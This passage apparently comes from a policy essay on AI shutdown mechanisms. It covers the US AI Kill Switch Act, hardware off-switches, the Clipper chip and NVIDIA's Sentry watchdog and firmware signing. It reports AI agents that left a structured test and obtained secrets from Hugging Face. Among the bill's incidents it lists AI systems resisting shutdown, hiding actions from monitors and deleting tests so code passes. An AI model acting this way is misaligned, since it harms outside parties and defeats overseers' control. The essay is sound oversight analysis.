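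The US government has already cut off access to AI models without using special hardware. Around June 2026, the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) identifies the models as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and calls the use of an export law awkward.

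### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to create a more direct power to order a halt. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company running the AI, not officials, would carry out the order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It would have to keep the technical ability to:

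- stop the model from answering requests;
- cut off its users;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

DHS could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage would qualify. An incident would also occur, even if nobody was harmed, if the system interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read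 literally, the criterion about unintended goals might cover a coding agent that deletes a test so that its code passes, although DHS's response would have to be proportionate.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would then have five days to answer. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a company that used the full 48 hours might be offline for a week before DHS had to reply. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

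The maximum penalty is $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would soon ruin it. But a company that earns $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day, and would lose five times as much revenue by shutting down as it would pay in fines. DHS could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue, and a court order would probably be a stronger threat to a company of that size.

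#### Incidents that begin in a test

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not have applied to it. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left it, since Hugging Face had never agreed to take part, but the bill's text is unclear on this.

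Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes as a further obstacle that the test used a model OpenAI had not released. An unreleased model has no outside users or revenue, so its developer might not count as a covered company for that model. The same gap could exclude most training runs.

Some exclusion for tests makes sense, because developers provoke dangerous behaviour to find it and would test less if every bad result could become a federal emergency. The bill could exclude whatever stays inside the test and still cover an agent that reaches an outsider's system.

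Companies would also have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, which is a long time for an incident of this kind. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach after an alert on 19 July, so its report might have reached DHS as late as 3 August, 23 days after the agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face.

#### No hardware requirement

The bill requires a "technical capability", which a company could provide in software, for example by having its servers refuse requests. It doesn't mention watchdogs or off-switches in chips, and it gives chip suppliers no duties unless they also run a covered AI system.

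This keeps the bill simple, but it leaves out anyone who runs a model independently of its developer. TJ Marlin, who heads the security vendor Guardrail Technologies and supports such a law in principle, says in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that criminals could use open or foreign copies that no US order can reach. He also warns that people would try to steal a company's shutdown button, fake an order or demand a ransom. A company could guard against fake orders by requiring a digital signature from DHS and confirming each order through a separate channel.

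#### Where the bill stands

On 26 November 2026 the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress doesn't, somebody will have to reintroduce the bill. House Democrats, who won a majority in the November elections, have since chosen Lieu to chair their caucus, which should help him.

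Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could apply before an incident and before a model's release, where Lieu's bill is weakest. But officials would have to act on a prediction, which is easier to get wrong and to abuse. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres as well as models in an emergency.

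### The case for a switch the owner cannot disable

Lieu's bill relies on companies to obey. Supporters of hardware switches worry about an owner that refuses, or one in another country.

Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes capping training runs at 10²⁷ operations, a limit that security features in the chips would help to enforce. Hardware enforcement is attractive because it can stop a training run before it produces a forbidden model, whereas a fine comes afterwards, when the model may already have spread.

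Such a limit is fairly practical to check because a run that exceeds it needs many chips. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need about 146 days to reach 10²⁷ operations, and one with 10,000 would need four years. Newer chips are faster, but a secret run would still occupy a large installation for a long time.

This also matters for international agreements. Suppose two rival countries accept Aguirre's limit, but neither trusts the other's word or wants the other's inspectors to examine its models. The FlexHEG design described earlier could certify the size of a training run without revealing the model, and neither country could secretly relax the rules for its own chips.

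A country can check compliance with an agreement without the power to halt the other side's chips. If a certificate is missing, it can demand an inspection, impose sanctions or withdraw. A remote halt would work faster, but each country would have to accept a device in its data centres that its rival might learn to trigger. Licences that need both countries' signatures would carry a similar risk, because either country could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign. Certificates are therefore probably easier to agree on than either mechanism, though they give less protection against a country that is willing to be caught breaking the agreement.

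US export policy has also started with checking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out that the proposed Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that would accept several methods, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

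Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to go further with a bill for 2027 requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That would bring the law much closer to the off-switches Petrie proposes.

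### The Clipper chip and the case against

Opponents often cite the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, but two government agencies each held part of every chip's key, so investigators with legal authority could combine the parts and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the investigators' access built into the Clipper chip. Each encrypted call included a block of data that investigators needed to identify the chip and recover the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A caller could therefore try random blocks until one passed, and then hold an encrypted conversation that the investigators' keys would not open. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up the plan within a few years.

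In August 2025, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued against off-switches in GPUs by describing Clipper as a central weakness that adversaries could exploit. Blaze's attack instead let users escape the government's control. This suggests that a skilled owner might disable an off-switch, while law-abiding customers would still risk an accidental or malicious shutdown. The comparison is limited because the government could have used Clipper's keys without the caller knowing, whereas an owner notices when a chip stops.

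In its statement, NVIDIA mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure. It notes that its GPUs are used in MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. This is a strong argument against putting a switch in every GPU. It is weaker against switches only in data-centre accelerators, with different keys for different batches, as Petrie proposes. But hospitals and airports use data centres too, so a wrongful halt could still be dangerous.

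NVIDIA's statement was also a response to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company published it in English and Chinese after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over the H20, a chip it made for China under US export rules. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote the statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

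A reposted news article, *Nvidia warns of disaster*, quotes the Cyberspace Administration of China as claiming that US AI experts had "revealed" location tracking and remote shutdown in NVIDIA's chips. This evidence is second-hand, and NVIDIA flatly denied the claim, but customers can't easily check the denial. China's questions therefore support NVIDIA's warning that suspicion of a shutdown switch damages trust, and they also show why a supplier's promise isn't enough to restore it.

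### Whether Sentry contradicts NVIDIA's statement

NVIDIA announced Sentry 13 months after its 2025 statement, which objected to hardware that could remotely disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. On a narrow reading, the two are consistent. Sentry runs on a separate DPU, follows the operator's rules and cuts off agents without stopping the GPU. The statement also made an exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user", and recommended several layers of defence.

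The operator's control is the strongest reply to the charge of hypocrisy, but that control is incomplete. BlueField-4 comes with every Vera Rubin system, so a customer can choose whether to run Sentry but not whether to have the processor it runs on. If a bank rents its servers, the cloud company may control that processor, and the bank's agents could then lose access to their model through a decision the bank had no part in.

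Who can order a halt also depends on who signs the DPU's firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls the device) and its updates. Manufacturers commonly sign firmware with a secret key, and the device rejects anything without a valid signature, which keeps intruders from installing their own version. But if NVIDIA alone holds the key for BlueField-4, it controls the software that applies the operator's rules. An update could make the DPU ignore a rule or, on a chosen date, block the only path to the model.

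This is still different from a hidden switch in a GPU. An operator that controls its own updates can refuse a new version or try it on one server before installing it on the rest. NVIDIA's customers already rely on the company for GPU firmware and drivers. The claim of consistency therefore holds if an operator can decline an update and keep its agents running. If NVIDIA could force an update, or let a required software licence expire, its own parking-brake comparison would apply to Sentry.

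NVIDIA's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is harder to reconcile with the 2025 statement. According to Infobae, NVIDIA introduced it in December 2025 to help customers monitor their own chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that a year later, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool for US government audits. The tool is no longer optional for those customers, though verifying where chips are is much less than disabling them.

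NVIDIA's industry association had called the Chip Security Act's requirements potentially unworkable. Foster says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and Foster says the company put nothing in writing. If his account is right, the company's public caution about tracking had less to do with engineering than it seemed.

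### What would settle trust

An obvious remedy for Sentry is to require both NVIDIA and the operator to sign every firmware update. Neither NVIDIA nor someone who stole its key could then change the watchdog alone. The operator would have to review updates promptly, since delaying a security fix would leave the DPU exposed.

The operator also needs a way to judge what it is signing. NVIDIA could publish the source code and build instructions, so outside experts could compile the firmware and check that its hash matches the official version's. A public log of every signed update would help expose a special version made for one customer. Attestation could then confirm which version a DPU is running, provided the hardware that signs the attestation can be trusted.

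For a switch that a government or treaty body controls, several independent parties could share the key, as Petrie recommends for licences. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance in a given year of being corrupt or having its share stolen. With one keyholder, the chance of a forged order is 5%. If any three of five have to agree, and their failures are independent, the chance falls to about 0.12%. Requiring all five would make forgery even rarer, but if each also had a 5% chance of being unavailable when needed, the group would be unable to act 23% of the time. If chips needed regular licence renewals, those failures could stop lawful customers' chips.

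Published code can't rule out a switch in the circuits, so somebody also has to inspect the chips. A laboratory can open a sample and compare its circuits with the published design, though this usually destroys the chip. If 1% of chips contained a hidden switch, inspectors would need to examine about 300 chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding one. If a supplier had altered only 1,000 chips in a million, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000. A country that suspects the supplier of targeting it should therefore choose the samples from its own deliveries, after they arrive.
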